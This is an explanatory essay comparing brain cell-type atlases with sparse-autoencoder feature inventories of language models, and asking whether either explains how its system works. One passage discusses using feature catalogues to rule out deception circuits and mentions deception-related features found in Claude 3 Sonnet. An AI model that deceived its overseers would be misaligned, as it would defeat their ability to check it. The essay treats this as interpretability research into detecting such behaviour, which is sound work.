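# Does cataloguing the units of a brain or neural network explain how it works?

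## What counts as a unit, a catalogue and an understanding

Neuroscientists and AI researchers both catalogue the parts of the systems they study. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) sorts the cells of the adult mouse brain into 5,322 groups according to the genes each cell was using, and maps where each group sits. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) presents a comparable list for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model (a program trained to predict text) from the AI company Anthropic. The largest version of that list had room for about 34 million entries, called features. One feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another to discussions of brain science.

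A unit is whatever a catalogue lists as a part, and a catalogue is a list of units with a label or description for each. People tend to say "atlas" for brains and "inventory" for language models, but the two words mean the same kind of thing. A complete catalogue might let someone explain why a mouse freezes when a shadow passes overhead, or why a model refuses one request and grants another that looks much the same. Whether it does depends on what each entry records and on what that person would accept as an explanation.

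### The parts of a brain

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own when those signals add up in the right way. Most signals between neurons cross synapses, small junctions where one cell releases a chemical that excites or inhibits the next. *The BRAIN Initiative*, a 2015 account of the American research programme of that name, estimates that a mouse has roughly 100 million neurons and a human roughly 100 billion. Nobody can describe so many cells one at a time, so neuroscientists group them into cell types.

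Neuroscientists had no consensus definition of a neuron type in 2015, according to *The BRAIN Initiative*, and in practice a type still depends on what the researchers measured. Yao and colleagues read the RNA in single cells, which shows which genes a cell is using, and grouped cells with similar profiles by computer. Matsliah, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system*, grouped neurons by their connections instead. For each neuron in a fruit fly's optic lobe, the part of the brain that handles vision, they counted the synapses it received from every type and sent to every type, then grouped neurons with similar counts. This method is circular because it needs types before it can count by type, so they started with types that human analysts had defined by shape, then repeatedly split, merged and recounted. They ended up with about 38,500 neurons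 in 227 types.

They worked from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses for each connection. Grouping the neurons by type makes such a map much shorter. The fly's compound eye has about 800 small lenses, each with its own light-sensing cells. These cells connect to about 800 neurons of a type called L1, which connect to about 800 of a type called Mi1. Two rules (light sensors connect to L1, and L1 connects to Mi1) replace thousands of separate entries. The map records only the wiring, not the signals that travelled through it while the fly was alive. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, for example, charts the neurons and chemical synapses in most of the fly's central brain.

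### The parts of a language model

An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives by a stored weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each of its layers produces a list of activations for every token. Researchers treat that list as a vector, x, which is an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

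A list of artificial neurons makes a poor catalogue because most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. So do many neurons in brains, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the network's internal activity that they take to stand for one concept or variable each. The stock example comes from the vectors that language programs assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found the term "feature" hard to define more precisely. They considered three working definitions and preferred, without insisting on it, one in which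 a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to representing.

Elhage and colleagues attribute the lack of a one-to-one correspondence between features and neurons to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were present most of the time, but stored extra ones in overlapping directions when each feature was rarely present.

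An example shows why rarity matters. Five features have directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, and one feature is present at strength 1. The reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each of the two neighbouring directions, and −0.81 along each of the two far ones. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the feature that is present. But if two features are present at strength 1, with one empty direction between them, the reading is 0.19 along each of their directions and 0.62 along the empty one, so the strongest reading is for a feature that is absent.

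Overlapping storage causes little interference as long as features seldom occur together, and in text they seldom do. Most sentences, for example, have nothing to do with any particular bridge. Google DeepMind (2024) suggests that a language model may detect millions or even billions of features, but that any one activation mixes only a small number of them. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far the result from toy models carries over to real ones. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues still could not say whether superposition is a true account of large networks or just a useful one.

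### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

If features overlap, nobody can read them directly from the neurons, so some procedure has to recover their directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained to rewrite the language model's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The equations below follow *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), with some letters changed.

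Researchers run a great deal of text through the language model and collect the vector x for each token at a chosen layer. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list of numbers z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, one for each dictionary entry. It does this as a layer of artificial neurons would, by weighting, adding and applying a ReLU, so no z is ever negative. The second half, the decoder, holds a direction dⱼ for each entry j and tries to rebuild the original vector from them:

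x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

(A constant vector, the same for every token, also goes into the sum.) In words, the model's state at this token is roughly this much of direction 12, plus that much of direction 40,318, and so on. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions together to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is a penalty for using the dictionary, and λ sets its size. An entry that is active at strength z adds λz to the loss, so using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than that. Most entries stay at zero on most tokens. Increasing λ makes the descriptions shorter and less accurate.

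The autoencoder could reduce the penalty to almost nothing, without changing the reconstruction, by making every z tiny and every direction long. Templeton and colleagues prevented this by multiplying each zⱼ in the penalty by the length of dⱼ. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, keeps every direction at length one. It also bases the penalty on the number of active entries instead of their total strength, as does the main training run of He and colleagues.

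In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in x. The approximation marked by the ≈ sign may therefore leave out up to 35% of the variance. The loss also doesn't measure whether a direction matches a concept or whether the language model uses it. Researchers hope that both are true, because short descriptions ought to be natural ones. McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the features the model is supposed to contain. Most writers call both "features", which makes it easy to forget that the match is a hypothesis.

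Researchers label each entry afterwards by gathering the texts that activate it most and having a person or another language model look for what they have in common. For the Golden Gate entry, Templeton and colleagues showed examples from the 20 texts that activated it most, and these mentioned the bridge. They then had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well the label fitted a wider range of activating texts, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique, warns against naming an entry after its strongest examples, because most of the text that activates the Golden Gate entry has nothing to do with the bridge.

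Even a well-fitting label of this sort describes only what switches an entry on, not what the entry then does to the model's output. Sharkey and colleagues would prefer descriptions that cover both.

### Four meanings of "understanding"

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal such as controlling it. That is a sensible target for a research field, but a person can have some of these abilities without the others, as with an old mechanical adding machine that has a crank and numbered wheels.

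Anyone who knows arithmetic can predict what an adding machine will display without opening the case. A saboteur who discovers that jamming a certain wheel spoils the totals can control the machine crudely without knowing what the wheel is for. A repairer with a box of spares can replace a cracked gear by matching its shape. Yet none of the three may be able to explain how the machine carries a one from the units to the tens. To do that, they would need to know its mechanism, meaning its parts, what each part does, and how the parts are organised to produce the machine's behaviour.

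A unit is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing the unit changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs in producing the behaviour, and relevance is weak evidence about role. For example, removing the crank handle from a mechanical adding machine stops it from adding, but the handle doesn't do the addition.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw a similar distinction for language models, using refusal as their example. If the activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, an observer can read refusal off that layer, but the layer may not produce it. If researchers overwrite those activations and the refusal rate changes, they have shown that the activations influence refusal under the conditions tested. This does not establish that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the same edit will work on new kinds of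 prompt. It is harder still to say what internal change would have made the model refuse a particular request that it wrongly accepted.

By that standard, a feature dictionary alone ranks low. Joshi and colleagues argue that a sparse autoencoder by itself shows only that a certain set of directions reconstructs the activations well, not that it is the only set that would. A good label predicts when a feature will be active, but that falls short of predicting what the whole model will do. Controlling the model, repairing it and explaining its mechanism all require experiments that the catalogue does not include.

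### Marr's three levels

In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard account of what a full explanation would contain. He held that an information-processing system has to be explained at three levels: the problem it solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. The problem for a mechanical adding machine is addition, and a full description also says why addition is the right operation. It suits a shopkeeper's bill, for example, because the total should not depend on the order in which the goods are counted. The machine's algorithm is the school method of adding decimal digits column by column from the right and carrying when a column passes nine. Its physical parts are toothed wheels, each with a pin that moves the next wheel forward one step per turn. An electronic calculator solves the same problem with transistors,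 probably using binary digits.

The levels constrain each other only loosely. Someone with an inventory of the wheels might notice ten teeth on each and guess that they represent decimal digits. That would be real progress, but the inventory would not show how the machine carries, which depends on how one wheel engages the next. Knowing the problem does not reveal the algorithm either. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network trained on modular addition, which works like a clock face, so that ten plus four is two. A person might use ordinary carrying, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. The researchers made sense of this method only in retrospect.

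Cell-type atlases and connectomes mostly describe a system at Marr's physical level. Feature dictionaries are meant to describe the algorithm, but they capture only part of it, because they list quantities the network may represent and omit the steps that turn one quantity into another. Sharkey and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder decomposing the activations that flow into and out of the network's mechanisms. Identifying the mechanisms themselves takes much more analysis.

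### What people hope a catalogue will do

The most ambitious use proposed for a catalogue of units, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, is to help show that a model is safe. Testing can show that a model behaved well on the inputs someone tried, but not that it will never deceive anyone, because there is no end to the possible inputs. The model's features, though, might be listable. Elhage and colleagues reasoned that with a complete list, one could make claims about all the features at once, and so begin to show that the network contains no harmful machinery of certain kinds. A complete list might also expose dangers that nobody had thought to test for. If every neuron carried a single feature, one could draw up the list by going through the neurons one by one. Superposition prevents this, which is why so much work went into sparse autoencoders.

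Elhage and colleagues would like to establish that no feature related to deception takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected units that together carry out some computation. In a footnote, they set aside the simpler plan of searching the list for a deception feature and finding none, because a model that represents the world has to represent unpleasant things too. It would need to do so to follow the plot of *Othello*, for example. Templeton and colleagues, who did find features related to deception, similarly caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. The refined plan is much more plausible than the simpler one, but it requires more than a list, since the people checking must know which circuits each feature belongs to and what those circuits do. Templeton and colleagues also say that their own list is incomplete.

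Neuroscientists call a catalogue of neuron types a "parts list" of the brain, and Matsliah and colleagues report that the field has often regarded one as a prerequisite for understanding brain function. Siegel's *Scientists unveil first complete cellular map of adult mouse brain* reports that Hongkui Zeng, a senior author of the mouse atlas, expected a complete parts list to speed up research into how the brain operates. A prerequisite can explain very little by itself, so a brain atlas that leaves behaviour unexplained has not failed by this standard. Matsliah and colleagues go further. They quote the maxim that nothing defines a neuron's function better than its connections, and use the wiring of newly found cell types to hypothesise what those types do in seeing motion, objects and colour.

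### Unequal access

Comparisons between brains and artificial networks have to allow for the much greater access researchers can have to the networks. An artificial network's complete wiring is stored in a file of weights. Anyone with that file can record every activation exactly, on any input, then change a single number, run the same input again and compare the results. Sharkey and colleagues say this degree of access and control is not possible in biological systems. Outsiders have it only when a company releases the weights, as Google did for Gemma 3 and Alibaba did for the Qwen3 models that He and colleagues studied. Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outsiders don't have this access to it.

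Brain data are incomplete. The RNA survey behind the mouse atlas covered about 5% of the cells in a mouse brain, and Matsliah and colleagues describe the parts of the mammalian visual system that researchers are now reconstructing as "tiny slivers". Data of different kinds are also hard to combine. Sequencing a cell in this way means taking the tissue apart, so researchers can't record that cell's activity afterwards. The fly connectome used by Matsliah and colleagues comes from the brain of one adult female, imaged after death. Data on gene use, wiring and activity therefore usually come from different animals, and researchers have to match them up.

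When a catalogue of a brain's units fails to explain some behaviour, a neuroscientist can reasonably suspect that missing data are to blame. Someone studying a language model has much less reason to suspect this, so artificial networks are a clearer test of what cataloguing can do.

Artificial networks are a worse test than brains in one respect, which is that their units are harder to agree on. A neuron has a membrane, so two laboratories can generally agree on where it ends. A feature is the product of training an autoencoder, and a different training run may yield different features. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on a language model's general training text mostly lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat conversations have one, even though the language model can be the same in both cases.

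## What cell-type atlases of the brain record and explain

Researchers can agree on where one neuron ends and still disagree about which neurons belong to the same type. To build a cell-type atlas, they group neurons using a mostly automated procedure, and the number of types they find depends on how they set it up.

### From tissue to clusters

Yao and colleagues sliced the brains of 317 young adult mice, cut out known regions, loosened the tissue with an enzyme and drew it through narrower and narrower pipettes until the cells separated. They then tagged each cell's RNA with a molecular barcode, so they could sequence many cells together and still tell which cell each molecule came from. This gave them a profile of gene activity for each of about 7 million cells.

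The team discarded about 3 million of these profiles because they came from damaged cells or from pairs of cells that the equipment had read as one. Large neurons break especially easily, so the atlas may lack some types from the midbrain and hindbrain. To fill the worst gaps, the team added 1,687 cell nuclei extracted separately from frozen tissue.

A clustering program then linked each cell to the cells with the most similar profiles and divided this network into groups whose members shared many links. It repeated this within each group, then within the resulting smaller groups, as long as the new clusters differed by enough genes. In the larger of the two main datasets, a gene counted towards the difference if at least half the cells in one cluster used it and the share of cells using it was more than 70% lower in the other. For example, if 80% of the cells in one cluster used a gene,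 it counted only if fewer than 24% of the cells in the other did. The gene's average level also had to differ at least twofold. Each qualifying gene contributed at most 20 points to a score that had to exceed 150, so at least eight genes had to qualify.

The choice of eight has no basis in the biology of neurons, and the team did not apply it everywhere. When they compared their clusters with slices of intact brain, they saw that astrocytes, a kind of support cell, changed gradually across the tissue in ways the clusters had missed. Some hindbrain clusters also looked like mixtures. They lowered the threshold from 150 to 80 for these cells alone, which raised the total from 5,200 clusters to 5,291. Another 31 clusters, mostly made up of the added nuclei, brought it to 5,322.

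Next, the researchers grouped the clusters. They used only 534 genes for transcription factors (proteins that switch other genes on and off), because the resulting groups fitted existing knowledge of the brain better than groups based on all 8,460 marker genes. The grouping program produced 48 groups at a resolution setting of 0.2 and 240 at a setting of 8. The researchers started from these groups, then split and merged them by hand until they had 34 classes and 338 subclasses. Another level, of 1,201 supertypes, lies between the subclasses and the clusters.

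Taking a brain apart loses the location of each cell, so the team also used MERFISH, in which fluorescent probes reveal chosen RNA molecules inside intact slices. They measured 500 genes in about 4.3 million cells from one male mouse and assigned each cell to the cluster it matched best. In a test using those 500 genes, the computer picked the right one of 338 subclasses 97.2% of the time but the right one of 5,322 clusters only 76.6% of the time, so the map is more reliable for subclasses than for clusters.

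The finished atlas explains some of how the brain is organised. Every subclass has its own pattern of locations, and types with similar gene use tend to sit near each other or in regions with a common origin in the embryo. The upper part of the brain has fewer neuron types, which differ greatly from one another, while the lower part has many closely related ones. Yao and colleagues suggest that the lower part mainly handles survival functions such as feeding and reproduction, for which evolution has preserved many dedicated cell types. This hypothesis would help explain why the brain has the cell types it has, but not how those cells make a mouse eat.

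### Why the number of types keeps changing

In October 2025 the Allen Institute, the Seattle research centre that led the work on this atlas, pooled its data with those from a separate atlas by the Broad Institute in Massachusetts. It clustered about 7.65 million cells and nuclei by the same strategy and got 6,721 clusters. That is well above the 5,322 clusters in this atlas and the 5,030 in the Broad atlas, which were close enough to each other to suggest that a mouse brain contains roughly 5,000 types.

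Other methods give far lower counts. Alzforum (2023), a news site for Alzheimer's research, describes two mouse atlases. One has 230 subtypes, based on the locations of RNA from 1,022 genes, and the other has 274, based on chemical tags attached to the DNA. A third atlas, listed in the review *Advances in the Comprehensive Tree Shrew Brain Atlas*, has 308 clusters. These projects differed in what they measured and how finely they grouped cells, so their counts don't really estimate the same quantity.

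Broad categories survive these changes better than fine ones. *Annotation Comparison Explorer (ACE)*, which presents a tool for matching catalogues, traces one type of deep cortical neuron from an earlier Allen catalogue to the whole-brain atlas. The atlas divides these cells into several types, though most of the new names keep the old family label. Feature dictionaries raise a similar problem, since researchers choose the number of entries before training.

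The count may have risen to 6,721 because more data revealed rare types that both earlier atlases missed, or because more data led the clustering program to divide continuous variation into more clusters. We can't tell which from the count alone, and Yao and colleagues warn that some of their clusters may not be true cell types. Properties not used in the clustering would provide better evidence.

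### Distinct families, blurred types

For *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020) collected such evidence with a method called Patch-seq. They sealed a fine glass pipette onto a neuron in a living slice of brain, injected pulses of current and recorded the cell's response. Meanwhile, a dye spread through the cell so they could later trace its shape. They then sucked out some of the cell's contents and sequenced the RNA. They did this for more than 1,300 neurons and reconstructed the shapes of about half of them.

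Inhibitory neurons in the cortex fall into a few broad families named after genes they use, such as *Pvalb*, *Sst* and *Vip*, and these families clearly differed in electrical behaviour. Within a family, the finer types mostly blended into one another. Scala and colleagues compared 200 pairs of types from the same family and found that types that differed more in gene use also tended to differ more electrically (a correlation of 0.60).

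Scala and colleagues accept that technical problems may account for some of the variation. They had only about 16 cells per type on average and made most recordings at room temperature, and noise can make sharp categories look smooth. However, random noise would not explain why cells near the genetic border of a type often behaved like the neighbouring type. Follow-up recordings at body temperature showed the gradient in one of the families. The researchers also found some sharply defined types with the same methods, including chandelier cells, a kind of *Pvalb* neuron that was genetically distinct and behaved consistently.

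Scala and colleagues compare the family tree of cortical neurons to a banana tree, with a few large leaves, instead of an olive tree with many small ones. If they are right, an exhaustive list of types may be unattainable because some types blend into one another without sharp boundaries. An atlas would still be useful, as long as readers don't take the number of types it lists for the number of distinct kinds of cell in the brain. But a cell's position within its family can carry information that its type label leaves out.

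### A reference for locating change

Atlas makers increasingly describe their atlases as references. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* (2026) presents the first major part of a planned atlas of whole human, macaque, marmoset and mouse brains. It covers a group of deep structures that help control movement, and draws on more than 17.4 million cells, about 16.1 million of them human. The paper compares an atlas to a reference genome, a standard sequence against which geneticists can identify variation. But it acknowledges that a genome is mostly a string of discrete letters, whereas an atlas has to represent graded variation as well as discrete types.

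The gradations between cell types are more obvious during development. A 2026 catalogue of the developing mouse visual cortex from the Allen Institute covers 568,654 cells from the embryo to adulthood and sorts them into 148 clusters and 714 subclusters. The accompanying study describes cell types as diversifying continuously, so sorting the cells into clusters means dividing up time as well as gene activity.

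Researchers can use a reference atlas to decide where to look. In *Brain-wide cell-type-specific transcriptomic signatures of healthy ageing in mice*, Jin, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared about 1.2 million cells from mice aged 2 months and 18 months, from regions that make up roughly 35% of the brain. They sorted the cells into 847 clusters and looked for clusters with an unusual balance of cells from old and young mice, meaning that the odds of a cell coming from an old mouse were more than about 5.7 times higher or lower than in the cluster's whole class. At least 14 clusters met this threshold, and most consisted of glia, the brain's non-neuronal support and immune cells.

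Two of the clusters that grew with age were microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, and their gene activity suggested inflammation and other immune responses. About 94% of all microglia belonged to another cluster, found in both young and old brains. If a gene becomes ten times as active in 2% of cells and stays the same in the rest, its average activity rises by only 18%, which a study of mixed tissue could easily miss. In Technology Networks' *Not All Cell Types in the Brain Age in the Same Way*, Hongkui Zeng, a senior author on both mouse studies, makes this argument for studying each cell type separately.

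Jin and colleagues also found 2,449 genes whose activity changed with age, most of them in only one or two cell types. Several of the most affected types lay around the third ventricle, a fluid-filled space beside the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger and energy use, and the researchers suggest that this area may be a hub of ageing. *Spatial transcriptomics of the aging mouse brain reveals origins of inflammation*, which compared seven anatomical regions, reported prominent changes in white matter, the brain's bundles of nerve fibres. The findings are compatible, since Jin and colleagues also found age-related clusters among the cells that insulate those fibres. But the place that stands out depends partly on whether researchers divide the brain by cell type or by region, and neither comparison shows which changes make an old mouse's brain work less well.

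Dividing cells into finer types does not always make a better reference. *Cortical GABAergic Neuron Dysregulation in Schizophrenia Is Age Dependent*, a study of human brain tissue, used 19 broad cell types to avoid splitting the cells too far. When a study divides its cells among thousands of types, it has fewer cells of each type to compare, which makes it harder to tell whether any one type has changed.

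Atlases also help researchers target a chosen type of cell in a living animal. In mice, researchers usually do this by breeding animals in which cells that use a marker gene also make an enzyme called Cre. Cre can activate other engineered genes, so researchers can make only the marked cells glow or change only those cells. Breeding such lines is much harder in monkeys and impossible in humans. The consortium behind the basal ganglia atlas therefore used its data to find enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that switch genes on in particular types of cell. It then built viruses that use these enhancers to deliver genes to those types in several species. Targeting cells this way may be the strongest practical argument for atlases, because researchers who can alter one type at a time can begin to find out what it does.

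### Does a cell's type predict its activity?

An atlas based on RNA contains no recordings of neurons firing, so whether its categories matter for activity has to be tested by experiment. Bugeon, Duffield and colleagues (2022) did this in *A transcriptomic axis predicts state modulation of cortical interneurons*. They gave neurons in the visual cortex of four mice a protein that glows when the cell is active, then filmed the cells while the mice ran, rested or watched patterns on a screen. Afterwards they sliced the same tissue, measured RNA from 72 genes and matched the cells in the slices to the cells in the films. In total, they recorded and classified 1,090 inhibitory neurons, which fell into 5 subclasses, 11 types and 35 subtypes.

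Responses to the patterns differed between the five subclasses, but the researchers found no significant differences between the finer types within them. Some cells were more active when the mouse was running, and others when it was resting and its cortex showed slow, synchronised waves. Unlike the responses to the patterns, these preferences differed between groups of cells at every level of the hierarchy, down to the subtypes.

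Even there, a continuum described the pattern better than separate subtypes did. Bugeon and colleagues calculated the single combination of the 72 genes that captured the most variation between cells, without using any activity data. A subtype's position along this axis accounted for 70% of the variation in preference for running or rest that gene use could explain. In one pair of neighbouring subtypes, a cell's position on the continuum between them predicted its preference better than its subtype label did.

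This is good evidence that a molecular catalogue contains information about activity, and it suggests a mechanism. Levels of the chemical acetylcholine rise when an animal is alert. Subtypes that were more active during running tended to use genes for receptors through which acetylcholine excites cells, while subtypes that were more active at rest made more use of genes for receptors through which it inhibits them. Bugeon and colleagues propose that this difference in receptors helps produce the difference in activity, but they inferred this from correlations and did not test whether blocking the receptors would remove the difference in activity.

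The result also shows a gap in the usual reasoning behind atlases, because cell types that differ in gene expression may not differ in function. *A layered standards framework for integrating single-cell and spatial omics data*, a guide to the consortium's methods, states the premise that cell types with distinct functions should be distinguishable by their gene expression. Even if that is true, two types may use different genes because they developed differently or sit in different places, and still do the same job. The subtypes in the visual cortex could be told apart by their gene expression but not by their visual responses. Small differences may have escaped detection, though the same statistical approach did detect differences in how the subtypes responded to running.

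### What the entry for a parvalbumin neuron leaves out

Parvalbumin neurons, the *Pvalb* family, are among the best-studied cells in the cortex, which makes it possible to separate what an atlas records about them from what researchers learned in other ways. The atlas entry gives their location, the cell types most closely related to them and the genes they use. Some of these genes are for making and transporting GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical, so a reader can infer that the neurons inhibit other cells. Other genes are for the channels and receptors that affect how a cell responds to its inputs.

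Researchers learned by recording from parvalbumin neurons that they fire unusually fast. One might in principle calculate this from a list of the neurons' ion channels, but nobody has a general method for doing so. Scala and colleagues built a statistical model that predicted electrical properties from 25 genes, and it accounted for about 38% of the variation across their neurons. Such a model can add electrical predictions to an atlas. But fitting it requires recordings from neurons, and the electrical information comes from those recordings.

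Cell shape also required separate study. Scala and colleagues traced the fibres that carry signals out of parvalbumin neurons and found compact, shrub-like cells, wide cells, tall cells and intermediate forms. Anyone building a model of brain tissue needs to know how many cells of each shape and electrical type the tissue contains. Existing mouse atlases did not combine these properties, so Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues made one that does in *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* (2026).

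Nobody could have worked out from the family name when the cells are active, either. Bugeon and colleagues found that the most common parvalbumin neurons, probably basket cells, were more active at rest than during running, while probable chandelier cells were more active during running. The atlas helps because its finer categories separate the two groups, but someone still had to record from the cells to discover when each group was more active. The basic entry for a cell type describes what the cell is made from, so it is less informative about activity than the label of a language model feature, which describes what activates the feature.

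Predicting the effect of changing these cells is harder still. *DNMT1 function in cortical PV interneurons modulates cortical network activity* describes mice that lacked the gene *Dnmt1* only in their parvalbumin neurons. Those neurons fired more, and spontaneous activity also rose in the wider population of neurons, even though parvalbumin neurons inhibit other cells. A fast rhythm that coordinates the population's firing weakened, and the mice behaved in ways that researchers associate with anxiety and depression. The study suggests that the network adapted to the altered inhibition. Nobody could have predicted this from the atlas entry for a single cell type, because it depends on how the other cells respond.

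Such an experiment shows that a gene in parvalbumin neurons affects behaviour, but it doesn't show what those neurons compute. Bugeon and colleagues likewise leave open what the cortex gains by switching between types of inhibitory neuron when an animal becomes alert. They discuss the possibility that the switch favours signals from the senses over signals from elsewhere in the cortex. Their argument relies on anatomical studies of which cortical layers the different cells' fibres reach.

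## What inventories of features in language models record and explain

Researchers can remake a feature inventory far more easily than a cell-type atlas. After training one dictionary on a language model, they can train another of a different size or from a different random start, and check whether both contain the same features.

### From single neurons to millions of entries

Researchers first hoped to list individual neurons. That hope faded because so many neurons responded to unrelated things, according to Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. In 2023 a team at Anthropic led by Trenton Bricken trained small dictionaries with sparse autoencoders and found entries that were much easier to interpret than neurons. A year later, Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to the 34-million-entry dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet,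 which covers one layer of the model.

The large public inventories released since then have smaller dictionaries but cover every layer. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each layer of these models has one part that brings in information from earlier tokens and another made of artificial neurons. Both add their output to a running total that passes to the next layer. McDougall and colleagues trained separate dictionaries, each with about 16,000 or 262,000 entries, on the output of each part and on the running total. They also trained dictionaries with about a million entries on the running total at four layers of each model.

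The project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, and McDougall and colleagues believed it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. By late January 2026, Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing features, had pages for more than 64 million entries from the collection.

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a similar collection for seven of Alibaba's models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. Every layer has two dictionaries, each with between about 33,000 and 131,000 entries, for a total of 544 dictionaries and about 37 million entries. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* presents dictionaries for a larger model, with 70 billion parameters. Anyone can download the weights of all these models.

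The totals greatly overstate the number of distinct concepts, because one concept can have an entry in each layer's dictionary. When McDougall and colleagues merged dictionaries from several layers, they kept picking entries that stood for roughly the same thing, and had to write a procedure to skip the duplicates. There are too many entries to label by hand, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents programs that have language models write the labels and then score them.

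Users also have to choose which dictionary to consult. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the dictionaries with 262,000 entries for most people looking for features connected to a model's behaviour, but says those with 16,000 or 65,000 may also be useful. If larger dictionaries only added rarer features to the same list, the choice would hardly matter, apart from the computation required.

### What a larger dictionary adds

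Bricken's team had conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain a network's true features. According to Leask and colleagues, such a dictionary would have to be complete, unique in having no equally good alternative, and atomic, meaning that none of its entries could be broken down into others.

To test for completeness, they trained eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. For each entry in the 1,536-entry dictionary, they found the closest match in the 768-entry dictionary by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Then they added the entry to the smaller dictionary and measured the change in reconstruction error. Entries whose closest match had a similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so they supplied something the smaller dictionary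 lacked. Entries with a closer match tended to increase the error, because the reconstruction then included the same thing twice.

Of the 1,536 entries, 657 had no close match in the smaller dictionary, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The error kept falling as the dictionaries grew, from 2.72 for the smallest to 1.14 for the largest. The first doubling in size reduced it by 0.50 and the last by only 0.07, but even the largest dictionary may have left features out.

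Many of the other entries divided up something that the smaller dictionary already covered. Bricken's team had seen this with base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A small dictionary had one entry for base64 text, and a larger one had three: one each for letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It resembles a clustering program dividing a cell type more finely. Splitting would be harmless if the finer entries nested inside the coarser ones.

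Entries in larger dictionaries do not always nest within entries in smaller ones. Leask and colleagues found some that resembled several entries in a smaller dictionary, as if training had combined them. To investigate, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of their dictionaries instead of on the language model's activity. It learned 2,304 parts and rebuilt each direction from about four of them on average. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

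This is good evidence that the entries are not atomic, but weaker evidence that the 2,304 parts are atomic, since they accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. The direction for Einstein may also be close to those for other scientists because the concepts are related, without the network building one from the others. Leask and colleagues say their methods do not identify the basic units, and that they are unsure whether such units exist.

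### Which oddities come from the training objective

Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. Six entries are enough to describe every coloured shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can instead list all nine pairs, so a blue square activates only one entry.

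The difference grows quickly with the number of attributes. Five attributes with ten possible values each need 50 entries but can combine in 100,000 ways. Seven attributes with twelve values each need 84 entries and have about 36 million combinations, more than the whole Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary could hold. A dictionary with millions of entries might therefore reflect millions of things that the network represents, or combinations of far fewer. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), a philosophy paper, points out that tens of millions of entries outnumber the words in the vocabulary, and argues that nothing pushes an autoencoder of that size towards the basic meanings that make up other meanings.

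The autoencoder's loss favours entries that combine features. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and both are present at strength 1. If each has its own entry, the penalty is λ + λ = 2λ. A single "blue square" entry pointing halfway between them can, by Pythagoras, rebuild the same vector with a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the combined entry as long as the dictionary has room, even though the network in this example stores colour and shape separately. If the penalty depends on the number of active entries instead of their strength, the combined entry reduces it further, by half.

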